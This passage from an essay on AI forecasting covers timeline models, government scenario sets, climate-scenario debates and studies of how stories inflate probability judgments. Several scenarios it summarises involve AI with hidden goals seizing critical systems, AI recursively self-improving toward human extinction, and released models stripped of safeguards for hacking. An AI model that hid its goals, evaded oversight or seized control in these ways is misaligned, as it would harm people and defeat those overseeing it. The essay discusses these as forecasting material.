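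The authors also replied to the nanosecond test, arguing that the ease of the next doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. Someone who assumes a much lower horizon today should therefore also assume a longer doubling time and shift the whole curve to the right. That is a fair reply, because the test changes one input but holds fixed another that should change with it.

It doesn't show when the curve bends, though. Growth could stay close to exponential for decades and still eventually reach infinity. Lifland told AXRP that the shape is very hard to set, and that people also disagree wildly about what horizon an automated coder needs. To set the shape for the new model, he used his own experience of coding to compare the difficulty of different jumps in horizon, without checking what his answers implied. His comparison of hours with weeks implied that each doubling takes 93% as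 much progress as the last, and his comparison of weeks with years implied 70%. If those figures applied to the whole curve and the first doubling took 4.5 months, the horizon would become infinite in 64 and 15 months respectively. Lifland settled on a median of 92%, partly because 70% fitted past data badly.

titotal concluded that nobody should base life decisions on such a model, and that people should look for plans that work under extreme uncertainty. The authors want robust plans too, but they argue that some decisions depend on a date whether or not anyone states it. A person who starts law school because AI is too speculative to consider has in effect assumed that it is far away.

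### The model of December 2025

By the time the authors replied in full, they were about to replace the model. In the new model, the horizon grows with "effective compute" instead of with time. Effective compute is the computing power used to train the leading AI, multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Progress therefore slows if investment slows.

The model simulates a feedback loop in which more capable AIs do more of the coding, which lets a company run more experiments, which improve the algorithms and make the next AIs more capable. The loop is limited because experiments need computing power as well as labour, and because each further gain in efficiency takes more research than the last. The milestone for full automation of coding is now the "automated coder", an AI that could replace a company's whole coding staff, which is slightly less demanding than the superhuman coder.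 After this milestone, progress depends mostly on "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them.

With Lifland's median inputs, the new model gives December 2031 for a superhuman coder, 3 to 5 years later than the old one, depending on which of the old curves one compares it with. The AI Futures Project breaks down the five-year difference:

| Change | Approximate delay |
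|---|---|
| New input values, mostly for the growth of time horizons | 1 year |
| Less help from AI before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | 1 year |

The authors say that the improvements to the model changed their views more than new evidence did.

The project published two updates in 2026. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. After METR revised its measurements and new models kept to the fast trend of the previous two years, Lifland cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.5, and Kokotajlo cut his to 4. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder needs, from three years to one, because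 a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him.

In August, the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its dates slightly earlier and changed its method more substantially. It no longer relies on time horizons alone to decide how capable an automated coder must be. It also uses AI companies' revenue and gives the most weight to "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2, expected the part above 1 to double every five months, and thought an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028.

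All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if three teams had reached it separately, because one person chose the inputs. The authors also admit that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

The August update also redefined the forecasts to describe what happens if progress is as fast as technically feasible. Readers who expect governments or companies to slow AI down would therefore need to add their own delay to the published dates.

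### Five thousand runs of the same equations

Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the inputs, such as whether the horizon doubles every three months or every six. Model uncertainty is doubt about the equations. A Monte Carlo simulation covers the first kind by drawing new inputs for every run, but all the runs use the same equations. If the equations leave something out, or the code has a bug, every run is wrong in the same way, and the spread of dates does not reflect that error.

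Lifland's revision of May 2025 shows how much larger the error from a model's equations can be than its sampling error. He tested each change with 5,000 runs, enough to estimate the median to within a month or two. One change, a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, moved the median of the trend method by 13 months. Five million runs of the earlier version would have reduced the sampling error without correcting the equations.

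A modeller can sample some model uncertainty by writing several sets of equations and drawing one for each run. The 45/45/10 draw does this for the shape of the curve, and the August 2026 mixture does it for the method of locating an automated coder. Someone still has to choose the weights. Lifland told AXRP that he gave the exponential and superexponential curves similar weight because he leaned towards the superexponential but many others disagreed. He later gave the superexponential curve a weight of 90%.

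Sampling among equations also covers only the equations that someone has written down. titotal sketched six curves, each with a plausible reason for ignoring data that didn't fit, and their dates for the superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never. In the "never" curve, the horizon levels off at ten hours. No run of the 2025 trend method could level off, because even if every doubling takes 10% longer than the last, the horizon eventually passes any level. Readers who took 2039, the upper end of Lifland's 80% interval, as close to the latest possible date would not have known that the model could not represent a permanent stall.

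Forecasters usually use judgment to account for the rest. In December 2025, Lifland added about a year and a half to his new model's median, mainly to allow for mistakes he had not found and possible shortages of training data. He had made a similar adjustment in April and was later glad he had. Kokotajlo mostly trusted the model over his own intuition, which favoured an earlier date, but he widened the distribution in both directions.

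Past revisions give a rough guide to how large such adjustments should be. The team's own corrections moved the central date by several years within eight months. The old 80% interval was wide enough to include the new date. The probability given to 2027, which mattered most for a story set in that year, was much less reliable.

### How loosely the story and the model were joined

According to Lifland's account on AXRP, the team did most of the computing power forecast early and carried the numbers into the story, where they were easy to adjust later. The forecast of takeoff, the period from automated coding to superintelligence, influenced the spacing of the milestones. Otherwise, the timelines and takeoff models came late, and the team used them mainly to explain its reasoning rather than to generate the story.

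The team chose the year 2027 in early 2024, before METR had released its time horizons, so the date can't have come from the published trend method. It was Kokotajlo's median estimate at the time. He thought that AIs were already good at most things except long tasks, and that a few more orders of magnitude of training on such tasks might be enough.

The story never depended on the model's calculation, so an error in the model weakens the story less than titotal's readers might think, and the model also supports the story less than its graphs suggest. Lifland and Jurkovic chose many of the inputs by judgment while the team had a draft set in 2027, so the model's peak near 2027 was not an independent check.

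### Publishing a story as one run

After titotal questioned the published graph, Lifland plotted the simulated runs that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027, as the story does. The team could have linked the story more closely to the model by picking one of those runs and writing the story around it.

To base a story on a single simulation run properly, the writer would publish the code, the version number and the inputs drawn for that run, so that anyone could reproduce it. She would also say how she picked the run. For a story about 2027, she could keep only the runs that reach the milestone in that year, draw one at random, and report what share of all runs she kept.

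Taking the whole run keeps the date consistent with the takeoff that follows. In the December 2025 model, 17% of runs have a feedback loop from research taste at least as strong as the one in AI 2027's takeoff model. Among runs that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% do, because conditions that lead to an early date also tend to speed up later progress. A writer who combined an early date with the median takeoff would get a story that starts fast and then slows down for no reason.

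The run would supply the dated milestones. In run B above, before any help from AI research, the horizon reaches one hour after 9 months, a working week after 24 months and ten years after 37 months. The writer would then decide what companies can sell, and what officials notice, when AIs can do a week's work unaided.

She would have to mark the parts that no run contains, such as thefts, elections, treaties and the AIs' goals. She could state probabilities for these and roll dice. Some of them would also change the run. If a treaty halves the computing power available for training, she has to enter that and rerun the path from that date. AI 2027's hopeful ending would need such a step, because in it the company slows down, and the timelines model assumes that nobody does. The model's August 2026 version simulates the leading company's training runs, partly to estimate the effects of limits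 on computing power.

A story tied to a run in this way would also be easier to correct. If someone found a bug, the writer could rerun the same inputs through the fixed code and tell readers how many months each milestone had moved.

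## Sets of contrasting scenarios without probabilities

Governments that plan for AI often doubt that anyone can supply the equations and ranges that a simulation needs, so they commission sets of contrasting scenarios and look for policies that would work in all of them.

### From a list of uncertainties to a few stories

Planners first list the critical uncertainties, the factors that would strongly affect the outcome and that nobody can predict with confidence. They give each factor a few possible values, combine the values, discard combinations that could not occur, and write stories about some of the rest. In the simplest version, they use two factors with two values each and write one story for each of the four combinations.

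The number of combinations grows quickly. Ten factors with five values each give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. A team that spent one minute on each, day and night, would need more than 18 years.

Morphological analysis makes the task manageable by having the team compare values two at a time. Ten factors form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, so the team makes 1,125 judgements. Whenever the team decides that two values can't occur together, a computer removes the 390,625 complete combinations that contain both. The method can miss conflicts among three values, though. A government can have any two of low taxes, high spending and a balanced budget, but it will struggle to have all three, and checking pairs would not reveal this conflict.

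Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI strategy, reviewed several attempts to build AI scenarios by combining factors. Hua and Belfield's study of EU competition law had 486 possible combinations. They avoided examining each one by considering the factors separately, but this ignores how the factors interact. For example, someone might generally prefer human-level AI to arrive in 20 years rather than five, but prefer five if AI turns out to be easy to make safe. Kilian and colleagues had 14 factors and 15,116,544 combinations. They surveyed experts about each factor and used morphological analysis to find four scenarios that matched clusters of answers. Those scenarios show what the experts expected, so they are only as reliable as the experts' forecasts.

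### The British government's five scenarios

*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK Government Office for Science, updates a set of scenarios that the office developed in 2023 with help from more than 70 experts. For the 2023 set, the office chose five critical uncertainties and gave each one two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. It checked the outcomes against one another and shortlisted 13 combinations. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

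The 2026 edition largely keeps this framework but treats labour displacement as a separate uncertainty, making six: AI capability, access to models, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. It scores every scenario from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty.

| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Few organisations give AI much autonomy, and the economy gains little |
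| Open Frontier | The same | Many companies and countries compete, and attackers outpace defenders |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | People still supervise most work, and the economy booms |
| Transformation Economy | The same | AI replaces many office workers, and most of the profits go abroad |
| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | During an arms race, an AI with hidden goals gains control of critical systems |

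Five scenarios can't cover all the combinations that matter. Take-Off, the only scenario with the top score for capability, has the bottom score for security, so ministers can't use the set to plan for extremely fast progress with AI that turns out to be safe. The scenarios also generally assume, as the office acknowledges, that more capable AI leads to wider use, although law, cost or public distrust could prevent that.

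The office says that estimating the likelihood of each scenario is outside its scope, but some of its findings imply that certain outcomes are more likely than others. It expects a few companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI until 2030, whereas in the Open Frontier scenario many companies and countries compete. A careful reader would conclude that the office considers this part of Open Frontier unlikely. The office also describes the middle level of capability as a continuation of current trends, so many readers will take it as the default.

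Someone who treats the five scenarios as equally likely gets a 40% chance of a slowdown, 40% for continued progress and 20% for a take-off. Those figures reflect only how many scenarios the office wrote for each outcome. The office added Augmented Growth in 2026 to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities, which is a good reason to include a scenario but isn't evidence of how likely the scenario is.

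### Ten endings from nine yes-or-no questions

*The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), sorts its five scenarios by the speed and concentration of AI development, but CFG used more factors to construct them. CFG says it began with 25 factors and kept nine that were as causally independent as possible. It dropped job losses, for example, because they depend largely on what AI can do. It turned each of the nine into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, which gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations.

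The team then discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It gives four examples, which together reduce the 512 to 210:

- AI can't automate AI research, and nobody knows how to align very capable systems. The team considered alignment less critical in such a world.
- The United States and China are in an AI arms race, although AI can't automate AI research. The team considered this unrealistic.
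- One developer is at least a year ahead of all others, the US lead over China is less than a year, and there is no treaty. The team considered this contradictory.
- Anyone can download powerful models, but no large-scale misuse follows. The team did not consider this unlikely, but thought that misuse mattered more to policymakers.

The third exclusion removes a combination that is possible under the study's own definitions. If a Chinese developer were a year ahead of everyone else, the US lead would be less than a year (in fact negative). The fourth exclusion can mislead anyone who treats the set as evidence. Because the team deliberately left out the cases where powerful open models are harmless, a reader may see these models repeatedly cause disasters in the scenarios and conclude that they usually would.

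The team grouped the remaining combinations into about ten narratives, wrote each as a year-by-year account, and revised them with 20 outside experts. It had assumed, for instance, that an arms race would lead to acute conflict. Reviewers suggested that the rivals might settle into a long standoff, so the published scenario includes both endings.

The Plateau scenario has two endings, which diverge on the result of one training run. The leading AI company starts the run in early 2027, using five times the computing power used to train any public model. In "A bright winter", the result disappoints and investors leave, but AI remains cheap and useful. In "Decentralised mayhem", the run succeeds, and a competitor soon releases a similar model that anyone can download. By December, outsiders have removed its safeguards, and criminals use it for a wave of automated hacking.

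The Centre considered assigning likelihoods but decided against it, because it wanted policymakers to think about each possibility and the decisions that could lead there. It still concluded that scenarios without disruption are unlikely. It also estimated how AI would score on METR's RE-Bench tasks in each scenario. For the end of 2025, it gave its fastest scenario a score of 1.21, which was also the median forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. On this measure, the fastest scenario began where forecasters expected AI to be, which a reader who dismissed it as an extreme case would not expect.

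### Testing a policy against all of them

To stress-test a policy, officials go through the scenarios one by one and ask what would help or hinder it, who would gain or lose, and what they would have to change. The Government Office for Science suggests prioritizing actions that are useful in several scenarios. If a policy works in all of them, officials can adopt it without deciding which scenario is most likely. But Convergence Analysis points out that most strategies will probably work in some scenarios and fail in others, and then somebody has to judge which scenarios are more likely.

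Suppose a health ministry has to decide who will read X-rays in 2030. The costs below are invented and given in millions of pounds. An option's "regret" is how much more it costs than the cheapest option in the same scenario.

| Option | Slow progress | Continued progress | Take-off | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train more radiologists | 10 | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| Train some and buy some AI | 25 | 25 | 40 | 30 |
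| Rely on AI | 70 | 15 | 10 | 60 |

National Grid, which runs Britain's electricity network, has used a rule called least worst regret, which picks the option whose largest regret, shown in the last column, is smallest. Here that is the mixture. The rule doesn't require anyone to state probabilities, but its result depends on which scenarios are in the table. Without the slow scenario, relying on AI is the cheapest option in every remaining scenario, so its largest regret falls to zero. *The Scenario Culture* finds the evidence for the rule weak, and adds that anyone who leaves out a scenario as unlikely has already made a judgement about probability.

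Britain's Department of Health and Social Care made a similar selection when it adapted the government's scenarios. It assumed high AI capability and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, arguing that its strategic question was how to deploy advanced AI, not whether it would exist. The choice is understandable because rapid change would put the most pressure on the health service, but it leaves the department without a scenario for testing how plans that depend on AI would fare if AI disappointed.

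Even a rough probability would help the imaginary ministry. If continued progress and take-off are equally likely, relying on AI has the lowest expected cost when the chance of slow progress is below 31%. The mixture has the lowest expected cost between 31% and 54%, and training more radiologists does above 54%. Officials don't need to agree on whether the chance is 10% or 25%, because relying on AI is the best choice in both cases.

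### The dispute among climate scientists

Climate researchers have argued for a quarter of a century about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse-gas emissions in the 21st century. The researchers who built them used six computer models and a wide range of assumptions, and held that nobody could assign a likelihood to any of the scenarios.

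In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, Schneider (2001) objected that people who want to combat global warming must first assess how likely it is. Two months later, in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001) replied that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not guess which is most likely. Nakicenovic had led the work on the 40 scenarios.

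The IPCC (2007) later recorded the arguments for and against assigning probabilities to scenarios. Schneider and others feared that without probabilities, users would pick scenarios arbitrarily or assume that all were equally likely. Reilly and colleagues therefore estimated a 90% range of 1.1 to 4.5°C for warming between 1990 and 2100. Wigley and Raper used different methods and got 1.7 to 4.9°C. The IPCC's 2001 range, published without probabilities, was 1.4 to 5.8°C, with an upper end well above both.

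Grubler, Allen and others answered that social and economic trends so far ahead are too hard to predict. The IPCC's lead authors had agreed unanimously that no method of assigning probabilities to a 100-year climate forecast was accepted and documented well enough to pass review. Their side also appealed to "deep uncertainty", in which experts disagree about both how the system works and what numbers to put into it, a disagreement that a precise probability can hide.

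The objection is strong against precise figures for a century ahead, but weaker against rough ones. The two estimated ranges of warming mostly overlapped despite different methods, and a reader who had both would have known more than one who had only the 40 scenarios. As the IPCC reports, some researchers also argued that if experts don't supply probabilities, decision-makers will supply their own, without the techniques experts use to control well-known biases.

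In 2014, for example, National Grid's outlook manager said that the company applied no probabilities to its energy scenarios, but liked to believe that each was "equally plausible" and that together they defined an envelope containing the true future. *The Scenario Culture* argues that calling scenarios equally plausible endorses the view that none is more likely than another. The claim about the envelope is even stronger, because it assigns zero probability to any future outside the range.

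A better reason to leave out probabilities is that they can draw all the attention to one scenario. If a department learns that one of five scenarios has a 50% chance, it may stop preparing for the other four. A team could reduce this risk by having officials work through every scenario before showing them the probabilities. Even without probabilities, a few vivid stories may narrow the range of futures that people consider, because a detailed story can make its outcome seem more probable and other routes to that outcome harder to imagine.

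Assigning probabilities to these scenarios is also technically difficult. The Government Office for Science expects the real future to combine elements of several scenarios and perhaps move from one to another, so their probabilities would not have to add up to 100%, and nobody could say afterwards which one had come true. It makes more sense to assign probabilities to events that people can check, such as unemployment exceeding 8% in 2030, and then say which scenarios include them.

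Researchers were still working on the problem 24 years after the exchange in *Nature*, when Rebonato, Melin and Zhang (2025) published *How to Assign Probabilities to Climate Scenarios*.

### How a high-emissions scenario became "business as usual"

The IPCC's next set of scenarios, the Representative Concentration Pathways, also came without probabilities. The highest, RCP8.5, describes a world in which governments adopt no new policies to reduce emissions. Many scientists and journalists called it "business as usual", as if it were what would happen without climate policy.

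But the absence of policy is only one of RCP8.5's assumptions. *The Scenario Culture* also lists heavy use of fossil fuels, a growing population and slow technological progress, which together triple emissions. Suppose there is a 40% chance that governments adopt no new policies and, if they adopt none, a 20% chance that the other assumptions hold. RCP8.5 then has a probability of about 8%, but a reader who relied on the label would put it at 40% or more. Even a rough explicit probability would have made this mistake less likely.

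An unlikely scenario can still be essential for some decisions. *Global-Change Scenarios*, a report from the US Climate Change Science Program, compares people who adapt to climate change with people who try to limit it. An engineer designing a sea wall has almost no influence on global emissions, so she can reasonably ignore the highest emissions path if she expects rising damage to force governments to act. Officials deciding whether to cut emissions need to consider that path, because if they ignored it, they would be assuming the very cuts they have yet to decide on.

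The British AI scenarios follow this logic by leaving out any action by the UK government. Probabilities shouldn't assume what the government will do either. If a forecaster gives Take-Off a low probability because she expects strict regulation, ministers can't use her figure to decide whether to regulate. They need separate probabilities for Take-Off with and without that regulation.

### Forecasts on the steps towards four futures

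In 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from advanced technology, ran a workshop that combined contrasting scenarios with conditional probabilities of this kind. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) describes the method and results.

The organisers first wrote four possible states of the world in 2030, based on how fast AI takes off, whether one actor dominates, and whether companies and countries cooperate:

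- In "The Pause Perdures", laws and social norms keep AI at about the level expected of GPT-5.
- In "Gatekeeper", an international organisation controls the only superintelligent system and helps to prevent rivals.
- In "Accelerando, Diminuendo", competing companies' AIs bring prosperity until people lose track of what the systems are doing, and the human population begins to fall.
- In "Crash on Takeoff", a company secretly uses AI to improve AI, and humanity is extinct by 2030.

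Experts then named developments that would push the world towards each state. The organisers ranked these and matched about 20 of the most important with possible actions by the US government or AI companies. Over two days, teams of technical experts, policy experts and professional forecasters estimated the chance that a policy would be adopted with and without an earlier event, and the chance of a dangerous development with and without the policy. The method resembles the Forecasting Research Institute's conditional trees, but it starts from four complete descriptions of the future.

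| Development | Median forecast |
|---|---|
| Limits on computing power by 2027 | 15% |
| A US–China treaty on mutual transparency about large training runs by 2030 | 16% |
| A joint commitment by three of the largest AI companies to restrain development or deployment before 2027 | 50% |
| A moderate AI catastrophe by 2030 | 80% |
| AI kills more than 10% of the world's population by 2030 | 2% |

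The 80% is less alarming than it looks because any disaster counted as a moderate catastrophe if it led a head of state or senior minister from one of five major powers to express concern in public.

The conditional forecasts were more useful for policy. One was about whether language models would repeatedly improve the program they run inside, which lets them act on their own. Participants gave this a 90% chance if governments did not restrict models' access to their own programming interfaces, and 67% if they did. They gave such restrictions only a 7% chance by 2027, so the overall chance of self-improvement was about 88% (0.07 × 67% + 0.93 × 90%). A campaign that raised the chance of restrictions to 50% would lower that figure by about 10 points if the restrictions themselves cause the difference. The campaign would achieve less if restrictions mostly appear in worlds where governments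 are already cautious.

About 20 people attended, and on average only five or six answered each question. Aldred warns against treating the results as authoritative, and some are hard to reconcile. Participants gave US limits on computing power by 2025 a 30% chance if a moderate catastrophe came first and 10% if not. A one-in-four chance of a catastrophe that soon is plausible given the 80% for 2030, and the overall chance of limits by 2025 would then be 15%. Participants also gave 15% for limits by 2027, even though that date allows two more years for them to be imposed.

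The workshop did not assign probabilities to the four states, but its other forecasts limit how likely they can be. "Crash on Takeoff" ends in human extinction by 2030, so its probability can't exceed the 2% the workshop gave to AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by then. Someone who read only the four stories and considered them equally likely would have given that scenario 25%.

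## Controlled experiments: what stories do to probability judgments

Readers who get scenarios without probabilities have to estimate their own, and the scenarios influence their estimates. Psychologists have measured this influence since the 1970s. In most of their experiments, people who read about, imagined or explained an outcome then considered it more likely, despite receiving no new evidence for it.

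### Adding a cause to an outcome

In July 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at an international congress on forecasting in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland both happening in 1983.

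The second group gave the higher probability, although by the product rule the two events together can't be more probable than the suspension alone. Tversky and Kahneman found the same pattern with a question about oil. They also found it with a question about a flood, which they had put to 245 Canadian students that April.

| Outcome alone | Estimate | The same outcome with a cause | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
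| Suspension of US–Soviet relations | 0.14% | Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension | 0.47% |
| 30% drop in US oil consumption | 0.22% | Dramatic rise in oil prices and a 30% drop | 0.36% |
| Flood in North America that drowns over 1,000 people | 2.2% | Californian earthquake that causes such a flood | 3.1% |

The estimates are geometric means, which keep a few very high answers from dominating the average.

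The conjunction fallacy is judging two events together to be more probable than one of them alone. In the best-known example, 142 students read a description of Linda, who sounds like a political activist, and 85% thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. When people rated the two statements on a scale, 82% of ordinary undergraduates made the error, compared with 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses.

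In Istanbul, no forecaster saw both versions of a question. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay on the rationality forum LessWrong, points out that this design avoids a possible misreading. People who see both statements about Linda might take "bank teller" to mean "bank teller but not a feminist", but forecasters asked only about a suspension had no reason to read it as "a suspension without an invasion". The essay concludes that extra detail can make a prediction more plausible but less probable, and asks readers how many details their favourite futurist adds.

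The design can't show which group was wrong. Some forecasters in the first group may not have thought of Poland. If an invasion was the most likely cause of a suspension, the scenario reminded the second group of something important, and the first group's estimate of 0.14% was too low. Neither event happened in 1983, but that is very weak evidence about probabilities this small.

Forgotten causes can't explain all the results. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether a man chosen at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. Everyone knows that heart attacks become more common with age, so the longer statement told the students nothing new, but 58% still chose it. When the heart attack and the age belonged to two different men, the error rate among 90 other students fell to 29%. The link between the details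 seems to cause much of the error.

A motive has a similar effect. Students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked four possible police findings by likelihood. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% of the students ranked it above the finding that he was a drug addict. When the finding was that he had killed an employee to stop them from talking to the police, 50% did.

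This should worry scenario writers, because most of their job is supplying causes and motives. The workshop test described earlier, in which an imaginary critic asks for changes that would make the story more plausible, encourages them to add the kind of details that raised the students' estimates.

### Counting cases instead of stating probabilities

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that the conjunction fallacy and several other errors largely disappear when people think about frequencies instead of probabilities. Jason Collins, who reviews the dispute in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, sympathizes with Gigerenzer's approach but much less with his wish to discredit the earlier findings. Tversky and Kahneman had themselves noticed that wording matters. When they asked students what percentage of men had had heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one,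 65% wrongly gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked for the number of men out of 100 instead, only about a quarter did.

This is an argument for publishing an ensemble, which gives readers counts that a single story doesn't. Readers who are told that 12 of 100 sampled paths contain a suspension, and that 5 of those 12 begin with an invasion, can see that the 5 are included in the 12. The advantage is plausible, but the experiments used one-line questions about heart attacks and bank tellers, so it may not hold when people read a long and gripping narrative.

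### Imagining and explaining an outcome

Merely picturing a story's ending can also change how likely people think it is. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning rated his chances higher than those who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups' predictions of its win–loss record did not differ.

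Carroll also asked some of the students to explain the outcome they had imagined, but this made no further difference. He concluded that people judge how likely an event is by how easily it comes to mind, which is called the availability heuristic. On this view, a vivid picture is enough, and the reasons in the story add little. In the heart attack experiment, however, the connection between the details mattered a great deal. Both effects may be real, and a good scenario would produce both.

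The psychologist Derek Koehler reviewed experiments of this kind in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) and proposed a different mechanism. To explain or imagine an outcome, people temporarily assume it is true and check how well it fits the evidence. While doing so, they see the problem differently, weigh evidence in the outcome's favour, and look for less information about the alternatives. Any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true should therefore raise their confidence in it.

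Writing a scenario forwards, with each finished year taken as fact, is such a task. If Koehler is right, it would have made Kokotajlo more confident in the years he had already written, whether or not that confidence was justified. He often found his own results implausible, so he was not fully convinced by his story. Still, a writer who wants a probability for her story should write down an estimate before she starts, so that she can later see how much it has changed and ask what evidence changed it.

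Sampling doesn't remove this problem. In the procedure described earlier, the writer draws an outcome, writes that period of the story, and then sets the odds for the next one. If she draws a major incident and spends a week describing it, she will probably overestimate the chance of another. She can guard against this by setting the next period's odds as soon as she has the result, before writing about it.

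Readers face a milder version of the same task. Tešić and Hahn summarise research showing that people become more confident in a claim when they are given an explanation for it, and that some features of an explanation, such as simplicity, make it easier to believe. A scenario that traces the most likely path usually offers a simple explanation, because its writer has left out chance events.

People who use narratives in planning often value them for drawing the audience in, which is also what makes the audience overestimate how likely a scenario is. *Anticipating futures* (Townend, Baden and colleagues, 2025) argues that narratives about the future work by placing the audience inside a scenario, that they achieve little without engagement, and that they don't guarantee success. If a narrative leaves ministry officials thinking that a cyberattack is twice as likely as it is, the error hardly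 matters when they are rehearsing their response, but it matters a lot when they are deciding how much to spend on cyber defence instead of hospitals.

### Support theory: what a longer description does

Tversky and Koehler offered a more general account in *Support Theory* (1994). According to the theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has a certain amount of "support", which is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of A rather than B is

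P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s is support. Breaking a description into specific cases, which the theory calls unpacking, usually brings more evidence to mind and so increases its support.

The tax authority's pilot from the earlier sections can serve as an example, with invented numbers. Suppose a reader gives "the authority extends the pilot" a support of 4 and "the authority ends the pilot" a support of 6. She puts the chance of an extension at 4/10, or 40%. Then somebody lists the possible extensions, to pensioners, students, nurses or shop workers, and she gives each a support of 2. The total for an extension is now 8, so her estimate rises to 8/14, or 57%, though she has learned nothing new about the authority.

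Unpacking the alternative has the opposite effect. If the same person also lists three ways the pilot could end, such as a scandal, a budget cut or a new minister, and each has a support of 4, the total for ending it is 12. The judged chance of an extension falls to 8/20, or 40% again. A writer who describes one outcome in detail can therefore reduce the distortion by describing the others in similar detail. A set of contrasting scenarios does this for the outcomes it includes, but any future without a scenario stays packed in "something else" and probably gets too little probability.

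In a search for the most likely path, listing 20 kinds of treaty separately can make "no treaty" rank first, because the probability of a treaty is divided among the 20 branches. The same list can have the opposite effect on a reader, who may conclude that some kind of treaty is very likely.

*Support Theory* reports experiments that confirmed the theory's main predictions. Unpacking affected judgments of probability more than judgments of frequency, which is another small point in favour of counting paths. The theory implies that when there are only two possible outcomes, people's probabilities for them add up to 100%, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, report experiments in which the sums were sometimes higher and sometimes lower. They propose an extension of the theory to account for this.

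### Experts imagine the break-up of Canada

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected forecasts from political experts for about two decades, tested what happens when such experts work through scenarios. The experts imagined many possible futures for Canada, including several ways it might break up, and for the Japanese economy. Tetlock describes the exercises in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), and the economist Bryan Caplan summarised them for Econlib (2006).

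Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100%. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada's possible futures added up to 158%. The experts also raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen, so their forecasts became less accurate. Tetlock's explanation resembles support theory. He suggests that an expert starts with a vague idea of Canada breaking up, then imagines Quebec leaving, the Maritime provinces staying close to Ontario and Alberta considering closer ties with the United States. The more vivid this becomes, the harder it is to keep the other possibilities in mind.

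Dividing every probability by 1.58 makes the total 100% again, but it restores the original judgments only if the exercise raised them all in proportion. Suppose an expert began with 80% for a united Canada, 15% for the loss of one province and 5% for a wider break-up, and ended with 78%, 45% and 35%. After division, a united Canada, the outcome that seemed dullest, gets 49%, which is 31 points lower than before the exercise.

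Tetlock divides experts into hedgehogs, who explain events with one big theory, and foxes, who draw on many ideas. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* describes the foxes as less sure of themselves, prone to saying "maybe" and "however", and the ones with modest but real skill at prediction. The exercise increased probabilities most among foxes who specialised in the country concerned. The hedgehogs' habit of scoffing at odd hypotheticals protected them from this effect.

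A fox's strength and weakness here probably have the same source. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that, in Tetlock's other tests, foxes who were surprised by an event changed their beliefs by about 59% of the amount that probability theory prescribes, and hedgehogs by 19%. Someone who responds more to real evidence may also respond more to imagined evidence, and a specialist has more material to imagine it from. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and Lebow (2001) found a similar divide in historical judgments, with experts strongly committed to a general theory more likely to reject the idea that history had nearly turned out differently.

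CXO Advisory, which reviews research for investors, lists probabilities that sum to more than one as the danger of open-mindedness. Open-minded forecasters (foxes) still do better overall than hedgehogs, but they should add up their probabilities, as anyone who samples branches has to do anyway. This check is especially important for people who write AI scenarios, because most of them are open-minded specialists in the subject.

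### Schedules made of plausible steps

Unlike the studies so far, research on the planning fallacy concerns when something happens rather than whether it does. Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross published the best-known experiments in 1994. They asked 37 psychology students who were finishing their theses to predict when they would submit them. The students also predicted the date if everything went as well as it possibly could, and the date if everything went as badly as it could.

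| | Average time | Share of students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| Best case | 27.4 days | 11% |
| Prediction | 33.9 days | 30% |
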